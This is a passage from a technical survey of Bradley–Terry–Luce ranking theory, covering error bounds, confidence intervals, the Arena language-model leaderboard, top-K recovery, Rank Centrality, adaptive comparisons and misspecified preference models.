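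Classical large-sample theory avoids this difficulty by assuming a fixed number of items. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that the theory does not directly apply when the number of items grows with the number of comparisons.

### The leave-one-out argument

The leave-one-out argument removes the dependence by fitting the model without the item in question. Physicists know the same idea as the cavity method. For item i, the steps are roughly these:

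1. Delete item i and all its comparisons, and estimate the other scores. These estimates don't depend on i's results.
2. Holding those scores fixed, find the score for i at which its predicted wins equal its actual wins. The error in this score comes from the luck in i's own matches and from an average of its opponents' errors.
3. Bound the average of the opponents' errors. In a random graph, i's opponents are a random sample of the items, so their errors are typical ones, and a bound on the total squared error is enough to control them.
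4. Put item i back and refit the model. Its matches are a small part of each opponent's record, so the other scores barely move and i's final score stays close to the one from step 2.
5. Repeat this for every item. A large error must be so unlikely for one item that it remains unlikely among all d, which adds a factor of √(log d) to the bound.

Steps 3 and 4 work best when all items have similar positions in the comparison graph. If an item's opponents mostly play one another, the errors in those opponents' estimated scores may not be typical, and deleting the item could disconnect the graph.

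### From complete graphs to general ones

In 1999, Simons and Yao proved that when all pairs are compared, the largest error among the maximum likelihood score estimates tends to zero as the number of items, d, grows. Later researchers asked how many of the pairs need to be compared. In the simplest random graph, every pair has the same chance of being compared, and each item has m opponents on average. About d × e^(−m) items have no opponent, so the graph is unlikely to be connected unless m is at least about log d.

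In 2020, Han, Ye, Tan and Chen required m to be at least log³ d, which *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) expresses as on the order of d log³ d comparisons. In 2022, Chen, Gao and Zhang used the leave-one-out argument to reduce the requirement to a constant multiple of log d, the order at which the graph just becomes connected. For 1,000 items, log³ d is about 330 opponents and log d is about 7.

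Real comparison graphs often have clusters, and some items have far more opponents than others. In 2022, Li, Shrotriya and Rinaldo bounded the largest error in any item's score for general graphs. Their bound depends on the spectral gap and on the ratio between the largest and smallest numbers of comparisons per item, so one item compared far more often than the rest can weaken the guarantee for all the others.

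Han, Xu and Chen avoided this ratio in 2023 with an argument called chaining. It starts with a group containing the item whose score is most overestimated and all items whose errors are nearly as large. If this group contains less than half of the items and the graph has no bottleneck, many comparisons connect it to the rest. If the errors outside the group were much smaller, the fitted scores would predict far more wins for the group than the true scores do. But the fitted scores reproduce the group's actual wins exactly, and chance is unlikely to produce that many more wins than the true scores predict. Some items outside the group must therefore have errors nearly as large, and these are added to the group. A second group is built in the same way from the most underestimated item. Once each group contains more than half of the items, they overlap, so the largest and smallest errors cannot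 be far apart.

Unlike these, Yanxi Chen's 2023 resistance bound, described earlier, gives each pair of items its own guarantee. It also requires only that compared items have similar scores, however far apart the best and worst items are. Suppose d items lie on a line and each is compared with the r nearest items on either side. If each item has on the order of d log d comparisons in total, then once r reaches about √d, or 100 for 10,000 items, Chen's bound is nearly as good for distant items as for neighbours.

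### A bound for every pair

Han and colleagues' October 2026 theorem keeps the pair-by-pair form but has simpler conditions. Let κ be the difference between the best and worst true scores, which is at most 2B. As before, H is the unnormalised Laplacian with each comparison weighted by p(1−p). Let R*_ij be the effective resistance between items i and j with these weights as conductances.

The comparison graph is fixed in advance and the outcomes are independent. The theorem assumes that κ stays bounded as d grows and that the spectral gap of H grows faster than log² d. Then, for all large d, with probability at least 1 − 1/d², the maximum likelihood estimate exists, is unique, and satisfies for every pair at once

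```
| error in w_i - w_j |  <=  C [ √( e^κ R*_ij log d )  +  e^κ log² d / (spectral gap of H) ]
```

The constant C is the same for every graph. The comparisons don't need to be evenly distributed among the items.

The first term bounds the linear part of the error, whose variance is exactly R*_ij. The second bounds the remainder, which arises because the log-likelihood's curvature changes between the true scores and the estimate. Each comparison therefore adds a correction roughly equal to the squared error in its score difference. The voltage across that comparison when a unit of current flows from i to j gives the correction's effect on w_i − w_j. Han and colleagues proved that these voltages, weighted by each comparison's conductance times its effective resistance, sum to at most (12 + 8 log d) divided by the spectral gap. The squared errors contribute the other factor of log d.

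With 20 items with equal scores and 10,000 comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, R*_ij is 0.0076 and the spectral gap of H is 263. If C were 1, the first term would be 0.15 and the second 0.03, but the largest error among the 190 score differences is typically about 0.23.

### Why both terms are needed

In the two-hub design described earlier, let each hub meet every other item k times. Adding items lowers the resistance between the hubs, but the spectral gap of nL stays at 2k. Suppose the hubs have strengths 2 and 1/2 and all other items have strength 1. Han and colleagues showed that the error in the estimated difference between the hubs is then approximately

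```
3 Z / √((d-2) k)  +  3 / (4k)
```

where Z is a standard normal variable. The second part is a bias, which makes the hubs look further apart than they are. Each additional item provides new evidence about the hubs but also adds an unknown score, with only 2k comparisons to estimate it. More items therefore reduce the random part but not the bias. (Han and colleagues credit the language model GPT-6 with finding this example.)

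Simulations with 2,048 items and 1,000 trials for each value of k tested the formula, whose two terms should have equal average size at about k = 201. The average error fell in proportion to 1/k below this value, as the spectral-gap term predicts, and in proportion to 1/√k above it, as the resistance term predicts, so both terms are needed to bound the error over the whole range.

### Uneven random designs

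The theorem also covers random graphs in which every pair has its own probability of being compared. Let q be the smallest of these probabilities. If κ is bounded and dq grows faster than log² d, then with probability tending to one

```
largest error in any difference  <=  C_κ [ √( log d / (dq) )  +  log² d / (dq) ]
```

where C_κ depends only on κ. The right-hand side tends to zero. Some pairs may meet with certainty and others rarely, because only the smallest probability matters. For 1,000 items, log² d is about 48, compared with the 7 opponents per item at which a random graph begins to connect.

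The largest error can still fall slowly. Han and colleagues simulated items with true scores between −1.5 and 1.5 and at most one comparison per pair. With 2,048 items and about 34 opponents each, the largest error in a score difference averaged 4.08. With 16,384 items and 96 opponents each, it was still 2.31, not far below the true scores' full range of 3. Typical pairs had much smaller errors, averaging 0.34 among 20 ordinary items in a related simulation with 8,192 items.

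### Confidence intervals for a score difference

An analyst can't turn a bound with an unspecified constant into a margin of error. That requires the distribution of the error. Han and colleagues proved that, for any pair chosen in advance, the error in w_i − w_j divided by √R*_ij approaches a standard normal distribution if κ is bounded and

```
(spectral gap of H)² × R*_ij   grows faster than   log⁴ d
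```

Under this condition, the second term of the error bound becomes negligible compared with √R*_ij. The linear part that remains is a weighted sum of many independent outcomes, none of which dominates, so the central limit theorem applies. The true value of R*_ij depends on the unknown scores, but the result still holds if the analyst calculates it from the estimated scores instead. Writing R̂_ij for this estimate, a 95 percent confidence interval is

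```
(estimated w_i - estimated w_j)  ±  1.96 √R̂_ij
```

In the example with 20 equal items, the standard error is √0.0076, or about 0.087, and the interval extends 0.17 either way. A difference of 0.17 corresponds to a winning chance of 54 percent. The two items meet only about 53 times, and those matches alone would give a standard error of 0.28. Adding the indirect evidence from matches with the other 18 items makes the estimate about three times as precise.

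Earlier proofs of normality mostly required more uniform graphs. Simons and Yao proved it for the complete graph, in which every pair is compared. For random graphs that are barely connected, Liu and colleagues needed at least (d log d)² comparisons of each compared pair, according to Fang and colleagues, where d is the number of items. With 1,000 items, that is about 48 million comparisons per pair. In 2023, Gao, Shen and Zhang removed that requirement for graphs only slightly denser, using a proof that leaves out two items at a time.

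The interval can be badly wrong if the graph is unbalanced. With 2,048 items and k = 50 in the two-hub design, the bias is 1.6 times the standard error, so a nominal 95 percent interval would contain the true difference only about 64 percent of the time. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they raised the expected number of opponents for 20 of 8,192 items from about 70 to 6,550. The average error for those items fell from 0.34 to 0.039, but their intervals contained the true differences much less often. Intervals for the other pairs remained accurate.

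On a real comparison graph, the intervals worked well even though the theorem's condition was far from met. Han and colleagues fitted scores to 124,005 professional tennis matches among 1,076 men, then simulated new outcomes from those scores. The spectral gap of H was about 2, whereas log² d is 49. For nine pairs of players, including four pairs who had never played each other, the 95 percent intervals contained the true difference in 93.6 to 96.4 percent of the simulations. The part of the error that the spectral-gap term bounds was at most about a tenth of the standard error.

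### The Arena leaderboard

Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, uses the BTL model to rank language models. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two models and votes for the better one before the site reveals the models' names (*Chatbot Arena*, 2024). Arena's *FAQ* says the site chose the BTL model because it has a good record with pairwise comparisons, is fast and makes it easy to add other features. The site was still adding new models in October 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*.

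According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, LMArena stopped calculating confidence intervals by resampling the votes and refitting the model many times in July 2025, and switched to a formula based on the central limit theorem. The formula gave nearly the same intervals with much less computation. That month, LMArena also introduced an improved scheme that gives votes less weight the more often their pairing appears, and warned that this widens the intervals.

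LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the announcement of the open-source code behind the leaderboard, includes a simple fit to votes released in July 2025. Four of its top ten models are:

| Model | Rating | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1124.1 | 10.9 | 1117.6 to 1130.5 |
| Grok 4 | 1093.3 | 57.8 | 1078.4 to 1108.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 (May 2025) | 1074.5 | 13.8 | 1067.2 to 1081.8 |
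| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1061.3 | 9.2 | 1055.3 to 1067.2 |

Each interval is the rating plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If a 400-point difference means odds of 10 to 1, as in chess ratings, one unit of score is about 174 points.

Arena also publishes a "rank spread" for each model. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above its own, and its worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Grok 4 ranks third among the ten models in this fit, with a rank spread from second to eighth.

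The rank spread is a conservative way to compare two particular models. The intervals of Grok 4 and DeepSeek R1 overlap, so Arena would count them as tied. But their ratings differ by 18.9 points, and if the two errors are independent, the standard error of that difference is 8.5. The 95 percent interval for the difference is then about 2 to 35 points, which excludes zero.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) criticised how unevenly the site had collected its votes. The researchers combined several data sets covering 2 million votes and 243 models. The highest daily sampling rate for models from OpenAI or Google was 34 percent, ten times the highest rate for those from the Allen Institute for AI. They also found that the site had retired 205 models without announcing it, while officially listing only 47 as retired. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which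 has its own models on the leaderboard.

If the BTL model holds, uneven sampling makes some scores less precise but does not favour any of the models being ranked. A model with a tenth as many votes as another has a confidence interval about three times as wide. The University of Michigan (2025) reports that its researchers found BTL rankings were accurate only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models, and that a newer model could appear stronger than it was. With few votes, chance can just as easily make it appear weaker.

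Retiring old models can reduce accuracy more. If they leave before many people have compared them with new ones, few votes connect the two generations and the comparison graph develops a bottleneck. LMArena still counts votes involving retired models, which preserves the existing links.

Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* policy, last updated in April 2026, still allows extra sampling of new and leading models. Arena argues that its weighting keeps the scores unbiased however often it samples each model. If the BTL model is correct, the weights are unnecessary, because ordinary maximum likelihood also approaches the true scores on any connected graph, and with a smaller variance. If the BTL model is wrong, the weights matter, because without them the best-fitting scores depend on how often each pair is compared.

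Private testing creates a different problem, because a developer can test several variants and publish only the best. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private variants from Meta before the release of Llama 4. If 27 equally good variants each had 1,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, chance alone would make the highest score about 22 points too high on average. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the researchers had greatly overstated the effect. Under the 2026 policy, Arena marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until the model has enough votes from after its release. If the final score used only those votes, the selection would no longer bias it.

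## How many comparisons are needed to recover the ranking?

Rough estimates of the scores can still give the correct ranking if the true scores are far enough apart. If two items' scores differ by 1, about 11 direct matches give a 95 percent chance of ranking them in the right order. If the scores differ by 0.1, this takes about 1,100 matches, and if they differ by 0.01, about 110,000. The number of comparisons needed therefore depends on the gaps between the scores, which analysts don't usually know in advance.

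### From score errors to the top K

Suppose a user wants only the K best items. Let Δ be the gap between the true scores of items K and K+1, and suppose that every estimated score is off by less than Δ/2. Then

```
estimated score of any top-K item   >  w_K     - Δ/2  =  midpoint of the gap
estimated score of any other item   <  w_(K+1) + Δ/2  =  midpoint of the gap
```

so the K highest estimates belong to the right K items, though perhaps in the wrong order. *Low Rank for Rank* (2026) uses the same condition, a gap of more than twice the largest error, in a method for ranking language models from sparse comparisons.

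The bounds on the largest error now give a number of comparisons. Suppose that the pairs are chosen at random, that the graph is connected and that each item takes part in about c comparisons. For scores in a fixed range, the largest error is at most C√(log d / c) with high probability. This is below Δ/2 if c exceeds 4C² log d / Δ². Since n = dc/2, it is enough to have

```
n  >  2 C² d log d / Δ²
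```

Halving the gap thus quadruples the number of comparisons needed. In 2015, Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh proved that no method can reduce this number by more than a constant factor when the pairs are chosen at random and the range of scores is fixed.

### Rank Centrality

Maximum likelihood is one way to get the scores. Another is Rank Centrality, the random-walk algorithm of Negahban and colleagues, which works as follows:

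1. For each compared pair, calculate the share of their matches that each item won.
2. Place an imaginary walker on any item. Let m_max be the largest number of opponents that any item has. At each step, select each of the current item's opponents with probability 1/m_max. If the item has fewer than m_max opponents, the walker stays put with the remaining probability.
3. Move the walker to the selected opponent with a probability equal to the share of matches that the opponent won against the current item. Otherwise the walker stays.
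4. Find the share of time that the walker spends on each item in the long run. These shares estimate the strengths, scaled to sum to 1.

Suppose items A, B and C play 20 matches per pair. A beats B 12 times, A beats C 14 times and B beats C 14 times. Each item has two opponents, so the walker moves from A to B with probability 1/2 × 8/20 = 0.2. The other probabilities follow in the same way:

| From | To A | To B | To C |
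|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

If the walker is equally likely to start on any item, the probabilities after one step are 0.433, 0.367 and 0.200, which are the items' shares of all 60 wins. After more steps, the probabilities also depend on which items each item beat, and they settle at 0.475, 0.348 and 0.176. Maximum likelihood gives nearly the same strengths for these results: 0.471, 0.355 and 0.174.

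If the observed shares of wins equal the true BTL probabilities, the long-run share of time the walker spends on each item matches that item's strength exactly. If the walker is on each item i a fraction s_i of the time, the flow from i to j is proportional to s_i × s_j/(s_i + s_j). The flow from j to i is the same, so these fractions do not change.

Like maximum likelihood, Rank Centrality fails when an item wins every match, because the walker can never leave that item. It can also be unreliable for items with few matches. When Negahban and colleagues ranked 83 drivers from the 2002 NASCAR season, two drivers who had each entered only one race came first and second. One remedy is to give both items in every compared pair an extra win.

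### Guarantees for Rank Centrality on different graphs

The original guarantee concerns the relative error, which is the length of the vector of errors in the strengths divided by the length of the vector of true strengths. Let b be the largest ratio between two strengths, and let m_min and m_max be the smallest and largest numbers of opponents. Once the number of matches per compared pair, k, is large enough, then with high probability

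```
relative error  <=  C b^(5/2) × (m_max / m_min) × (1/ξ) × √( log d / (k m_max) )
```

Here ξ is the spectral gap of a simple random walk that moves to a random opponent on the comparison graph at each step. Like the Laplacian's spectral gap, it is small when the graph has a bottleneck. The guarantee is close to the best possible on random graphs.

For other graphs the bound can be very weak. Hendrickx and colleagues compared it with their own guarantee for least squares on the log-odds. Their guarantee depends on the largest effective resistance between any two items. The table leaves out logarithms, the common factor 1/√k and the dependence on b.

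| Graph | Rank Centrality, original bound | Resistance bound |
|---|---|---|
| Path or cycle | d² | √d |
| Square grid | d | constant |
| Three-dimensional grid | d^(2/3) | constant |
| Star | √d | constant |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | d^1.5 | constant |
| Two complete graphs joined by a long path | d^3.5 | √d |
| Random graph, barely connected | constant | constant |

On a path of 100 items, the two entries are 10,000 and 10. Guaranteeing the same error would take a million times as many matches per pair with the first bound as with the second. (Strictly, the original theorem gives no guarantee at all for a path, star or grid. Its definition of ξ includes the walk's most negative eigenvalue, which makes ξ zero on these graphs. The table uses only the second-largest eigenvalue.)

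The table compares what has been proved about the algorithms, whose actual performance may differ much less. In October 2026, *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* bounded the largest error of both Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood by order 1/√(spectral gap of nL), up to logarithms and the spread of strengths. On a path, this bound is of order d/√k, which is smaller than the original bound by a factor of d but still larger than the resistance bound. Adding comparisons can't make the new bound worse, but it can worsen the original one, because giving one item many more opponents raises m_max.

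### Do both methods recover the top K equally well?

Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, proved that Rank Centrality and maximum likelihood (with a small penalty on large scores) both identify the top K exactly from a constant multiple of d log d / Δ² comparisons, which is the smallest possible order. Their result assumes random pairs and a fixed range of scores. An earlier proof for Rank Centrality needed at least about √(d log d) opponents per item, which is 83 for 1,000 items, while theirs needs only a constant multiple of log d.

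In their simulation of 200 items, the two methods were almost equally good at finding the top ten. But the result for d log d / Δ² leaves the constant open, so one method could still need several times as many comparisons as the other. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2020), in *Partial Recovery for Top-k Ranking*, worked out the constants, and also showed that maximum likelihood doesn't need the penalty. For large d, a method recovers the top K exactly if

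```
c Δ² / V  >  2 ( √(log K) + √(log(d-K)) )²
```

where c is the number of comparisons per item and V depends on the method, on K/d and on the range of the scores.

One way to understand the formula is to treat each score's error as normal with variance V/c. In the hardest case, the top K items all have the same true score, and so do the other d−K items. The lowest estimate among the top K is then about √(2 log K) standard errors too low, and the highest estimate among the others is about √(2 log(d−K)) standard errors too high. The ranking recovers the correct top K if the gap between the two groups' true scores is larger than the sum of these two errors.

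When scores are nearly equal, V is 4 for both methods. Finding the top 10 of 100 items with a gap of 0.2 then takes about 2,650 comparisons per item, or 132,000 in total. With a gap of 0.4, the total falls to about 33,000.

When the scores have a wider range, V differs between the methods. If a quarter of the items count as top and the scores have a range of 2, the worst-case V is 7.1 for maximum likelihood and 7.6 for Rank Centrality. With a range of 4, the values are 13.2 and 37.4, so Rank Centrality needs 2.8 times as many comparisons. Chen, Gao and Zhang proved that no method can improve on the constant for maximum likelihood, although their proof requires k to be at least of order log⁸ d.

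The difference comes from how the two methods weight the results. Both look for strengths at which each item's results are neither better nor worse than predicted overall. If each compared pair meets equally often, the conditions for item i are

```
maximum likelihood:   sum over opponents j of              (F_ij - s_i/(s_i + s_j))  =  0
Rank Centrality:      sum over opponents j of  (s_i + s_j) (F_ij - s_i/(s_i + s_j))  =  0
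```

where F_ij is the share of matches against j that i won. Rank Centrality gives more weight to matches against strong opponents. An opponent whose score is 4 higher counts 28 times as much as an equal one, even though the result of such a lopsided match says little about item i.

This also explains the earlier simulation. Chen, Fan and colleagues gave all the top items one strength and all the others a slightly lower one, so the weights were nearly equal. When Chen, Gao and Zhang simulated 200 items with scores spread over a range of about 10, maximum likelihood did better in every case, usually by a wide margin.

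### Allowing a few mistakes

A recruiter who shortlists 50 of 200 candidates may not mind if one or two of them don't belong there. If K is a fixed fraction of d, Chen, Gao and Zhang showed that the share of wrong choices is at most about

```
exp( - c Δ² / (8V) )
```

An item's estimated score falls on the wrong side of the gap's midpoint only if its error exceeds Δ/2. If the error is normal with variance V/c, the probability of this is roughly the expression above.

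Because V appears in the exponent, the advantage of maximum likelihood grows as mistakes become rarer. In the example with a range of 4, the number of comparisons that reduces maximum likelihood's worst-case share of mistakes to 1 in 1,000 reduces Rank Centrality's only to about 1 in 11.

A short list is harder to get approximately right than a long one. The share of mistakes in the top quarter approaches zero as long as cΔ²/V grows without limit, however slowly. For the top 5, cΔ²/V must exceed 2 log d, or about 14 for 1,000 items, because hundreds of items lie outside the list, and even a small chance of overestimating each one can fill its few places with wrong items. A long list is harder to get exactly right, because more items lie near the boundary and at least one mistake is more likely. With 1,000 items, exact recovery requires cΔ²/V to exceed about 30 for the top 5 and 48 for the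 top 250.

### Ranking every item

A full ranking has a boundary between every two neighbours. Chen, Gao and Zhang (2022), in *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, measured its error by Kendall's tau distance, which they define as the number of pairs in the wrong order divided by d. They assumed that the scores are roughly evenly spaced, with neighbours about β apart, and that the pairs are random. The minimax risk depends on the ratio

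```
S  =  c β² / (the larger of 1 and dβ)
```

and, up to constants, it is

```
exp( - order of S )            if S > 1
the smaller of d and 1/√S      if S <= 1
```

When S is small, the standard error of a score is much larger than the spacing between neighbouring scores. Each item is confused with about 1/√S others, and this number falls only as the inverse square root of the number of comparisons. When S is large, the standard error is smaller than the spacing, so only immediate neighbours are likely to swap places, and the chance of a swap falls exponentially with the number of comparisons.

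The change is visible in a large-sample calculation for 100 items with scores 0.01 apart, treating all matches as even:

| Comparisons per item | Standard error, in spacings | Expected pairs in wrong order, of 4,950 |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 4 | 193 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 87 |
| 40,000 | 1 | 33 |
| 160,000 | 0.5 | 8 |
| 640,000 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

At first, four times as many comparisons roughly halve the number of mistakes. The last fourfold increase removes nearly all of them.

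The factor dβ matters when the scores span a range wider than 1. Wider spacing makes neighbours easier to tell apart, but it also leaves each item with fewer opponents of similar strength, and matches against much stronger or weaker opponents provide almost no information. Doubling the spacing therefore doubles S instead of quadrupling it.

If the range of scores is bounded, ranking the items by their maximum likelihood scores achieves the minimax rate. For wider ranges, Chen, Gao and Zhang proposed an algorithm that uses some of the matches to sort the items into leagues, as in football, by counting how many opponents clearly dominate each item. It then fits scores by maximum likelihood to the remaining matches between items of similar strength in the same or nearby leagues. It orders items at least two leagues apart by league alone. The algorithm achieves the minimax rate if k grows faster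 than log d.

### Choosing pairs as the results come in

All the results so far assume that the pairs are fixed before anyone sees an outcome. An experimenter who can choose the next pairs after seeing earlier results can stop testing items that are clearly in or out of the top K. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) analyses a simple algorithm of this kind. In each round, the algorithm compares every undecided item with a randomly chosen opponent. It keeps a confidence interval for each item's share of wins, and stops testing an item once the intervals show clearly whether it is in the top K.

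Let τ_i be the chance that item i beats a randomly chosen other item. Under the BTL model, ranking by τ gives the same order as ranking by score. With τ_1 the highest, the numbers of comparisons needed are, up to constants and, for the adaptive method, logarithms:

```
pairs chosen at random in advance:   d log d / (τ_K - τ_(K+1))²

pairs chosen adaptively:             sum over top-K items i of   1 / (τ_i - τ_(K+1))²
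                                     + sum over other items i of   1 / (τ_K - τ_i)²
```

The fixed design compares every item as often as the two at the boundary require, whereas the adaptive one compares each item only as often as its own gap requires. If the values of τ are evenly spaced 1/d apart, the fixed design needs about d³ comparisons and the adaptive one about d², ignoring logarithms. Finding the top 50 of 100 such items takes 1,000,000 comparisons with the fixed design and about 32,500 with the adaptive one, ignoring constants and logarithms. If the top items all share one value of τ and the rest all share another, adaptive choice saves no comparisons, because every item has the same gap.

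The algorithm doesn't assume the BTL model, but Heckel and colleagues proved that a method that did would save at most a logarithmic factor in comparisons, as long as no outcome is nearly certain. The number of comparisons must still be at least a constant times the adaptive sum above. The BTL model lets an analyst correct for the strength of an item's opponents, but that correction matters little when the opponents are chosen at random. The remaining error comes from luck in the item's own matches, and only more matches can reduce it.

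The constant in this lower bound, before a factor for the desired confidence, is 0.16 if every item has at least a 3/8 chance of winning each match. It falls to 0.01 if the scores lie between −1 and 1, and to about one ten-millionth if they lie between −3 and 3. The BTL model could therefore help a lot when outcomes are very lopsided. If the better item always wins, finding the best one becomes a sorting problem, which takes on the order of d log d comparisons, while the algorithm of Heckel and colleagues would use d² log d. In their simulations with ten items, the algorithm needed fewer comparisons than two methods designed for structured models like BTL, except when the largest winning chance was close to 1.

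The savings may be smaller in practice. *Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025) tried the same algorithm on two data sets with budgets of 8 to 256 comparisons. The algorithm left many pairs unresolved and was barely more accurate than counting wins, which also ran faster because the comparisons could be made in parallel. This is partly because the confidence intervals used in the proof are very wide. Heckel and colleagues found that narrower intervals saved many comparisons and still kept the error rate within the limit.

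Adaptive choice also complicates the analysis of the data, because the comparison graph then depends on the outcomes, while the usual proofs treat it as fixed. *Graph-monotone entrywise guarantees for MLE and Rank Centrality on general comparison graphs* proves that the MLE and Rank Centrality remain accurate if an initial set of comparisons was fixed in advance, even when an adversary who has seen the outcomes of that set chooses which further pairs to compare.

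## What happens if the Bradley-Terry-Luce model is wrong?

The guarantees so far assume that one score per item determines every winning probability. This assumption can fail when a tennis player struggles against a particular style of play, or when raters disagree and no set of scores can reproduce their average preferences. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) asked which ranking algorithms still find the best ranking in such cases.

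### The best ranking when there are no true scores

In Rajkumar and Agarwal's setup, each comparison is between a randomly drawn pair of items, and every pair has some chance of being drawn. The outcome follows the preference matrix, the table of true winning probabilities for every pair. These probabilities can be anything, as long as the two items' chances of winning add up to 1 in each pair. Since there may be no true scores to recover, Rajkumar and Agarwal define the optimal ranking as the one least likely to disagree with a random comparison.

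If the pairwise majorities contain no cycle, the best ranking places the likelier winner of every pair above the other item, however often each pair meets. But if A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, every ranking contradicts at least one majority. The best ranking then depends on how often each pair meets and how lopsided its matches are.

Rajkumar and Agarwal considered three conditions on the preference matrix, each more general than the last:

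- **BTL:** some set of scores reproduces every winning probability.
- **Low-noise:** if item i beats item j more than half the time, then i also has the higher total when its chances of beating each of the other items are added up.
- **Generalised low-noise:** the same holds for a weighted total, in which the chance of beating item k counts with some weight a_k. The weights are the same for all items and may be negative.

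In symbols, the generalised condition requires weights such that

```
P(i beats j) > 1/2   implies   sum over k of a_k P(i beats k)  >  sum over k of a_k P(j beats k)
```

where an item's chance of beating itself counts as zero. Setting all the weights to 1 gives the low-noise condition. None of the three conditions allows a cycle of majorities, because each makes the majorities follow the order of a single number per item.

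### Which algorithms find it?

They compared five algorithms. Maximum likelihood and Rank Centrality, the random-walk method, are already familiar. The other three also start from the observed share of wins in each pair:

- Least squares fits scores to the log-odds of these shares, as Hendrickx and colleagues later did. If all pairs count equally, an item's score is proportional to the sum of its log-odds against the others.
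- Borda count adds up an item's shares of wins against all the others. It takes its name from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed a voting rule of this kind in the 18th century. Because this version adds shares and not raw wins, an item gains nothing from playing more often.
- SVM-RankAggregation learns the weights in the generalised condition. For each pair, it subtracts one item's list of shares from the other's and labels the result with the item that won more of their matches. A support vector machine, a standard method for separating two classes, then looks for weights that predict all the labels. The weighted totals give the ranking.

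The table shows where each algorithm converges to an optimal ranking as the data grow.

| Algorithm | BTL | Low-noise | Generalised low-noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank Centrality | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Least squares | Yes | Not always | Not always |
| Borda count | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Maximum likelihood | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| SVM-RankAggregation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It is surprising that maximum likelihood does better than least squares, since both fit a BTL model.

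### A four-item example

Rajkumar and Agarwal give an example of a four-item matrix with column sums of 1.18, 1.20, 1.76 and 1.86. Ranking by these sums gives the right order, but least squares swaps items 1 and 2, and items 3 and 4. The illustrative matrix below differs from theirs but has the same column sums and leads to the same two swaps. Each entry is the chance that the column's item beats the row's item.

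| Opponent | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | – | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Item 2 | 0.35 | – | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Item 3 | 0.49 | 0.06 | – | 0.69 |
| Item 4 | 0.34 | 0.49 | 0.31 | – |
| **Column sum (Borda count)** | 1.18 | 1.20 | 1.76 | 1.86 |
| **Maximum likelihood score** | −0.33 | −0.31 | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| **Least squares score** | −0.33 | −0.54 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| **Rank Centrality share** | 0.179 | 0.171 | 0.293 | 0.357 |

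The higher-numbered item wins most matches in every pair, so the optimal ranking is 4, 3, 2, 1. The column sums increase in the same order, so the matrix is low-noise. But it is far from BTL, because item 2 usually beats item 1 and item 3 nearly always beats item 2, yet items 1 and 3 are almost even.

To find the least squares scores, take the log-odds of each entry, add up each column and divide by four. For items 3 and 4 this gives

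```
item 3:   (0.04 + 2.75 - 0.80) / 4  =  0.50
item 4:   (0.66 + 0.04 + 0.80) / 4  =  0.38
```

Least squares ranks item 3 first because of its lopsided record against item 2. The log-odds for a 0.94 chance of winning are about 69 times those for a 0.51 chance, although the chance itself is less than twice as large. The same record pushes item 2 below item 1. The mistake is substantial, since a random comparison disagrees with the least squares ranking 45 percent of the time and with the optimal ranking 34 percent of the time. Rank Centrality places items 3 and 4 correctly but swaps items 1 and 2 by a narrow margin.

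More data would not help, because these are the true probabilities. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) describes how any table of differences between items splits into a part that scores can explain and a cyclic part. When all pairs count equally, least squares recovers the first part, but the resulting order may place an item above one that beats it more than half the time.

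Borda count and maximum likelihood can fail too. Suppose A beats both B and C 51 percent of the time, while B beats C 99 percent of the time. The majorities give the order A, B, C, but the Borda totals are 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so B comes first. The generalised condition still holds, because giving matches against A a weight of 0 and the others a weight of 1 produces totals of 1.02, 0.99 and 0.01. The mistake is minor here, since ranking B first raises the chance of disagreeing with a random comparison only from 33.0 to 33.7 percent.

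The generalised condition holds for almost every preference matrix without a cycle of majorities. This is because almost every matrix is invertible, and for an invertible matrix, weights can be chosen to produce any desired set of totals, and so any desired order. However, the weights may be large and the margins between totals tiny, in which case small errors in the observed shares can change the ranking.

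### Why maximum likelihood agrees with Borda count

If every pair counts equally, maximum likelihood always ranks the items in the same order as Borda count, whether or not the BTL model is true. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) gives a short proof. It starts from the familiar condition that the fitted scores must reproduce each item's wins. When every pair counts equally, this means that for every item i

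```
sum over j of P(i beats j)   =   sum over j of  1 / (1 + exp(-(w_i - w_j)))
```

where both sums leave out i itself. The left side is i's Borda total.

Suppose that item i has a higher fitted score than item m. Under the fitted model, i is then more likely than m to beat any third item, and i beats m with probability above 1/2. Every term on the right is therefore larger for i than the corresponding term for m, so i has the higher Borda total. Items with equal scores have equal totals by the same argument, so fitted scores and Borda totals rank the items in the same order.

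This explains why maximum likelihood tolerates low-noise matrices. The fitted scores must reproduce each item's total, even though they can predict individual matches badly. In the example above, they give item 3 only a 64 percent chance against item 2. This property is specific to the logistic curve. In the Thurstone model, the corresponding equations give extra weight to lopsided pairs, so the order can differ from Borda's.

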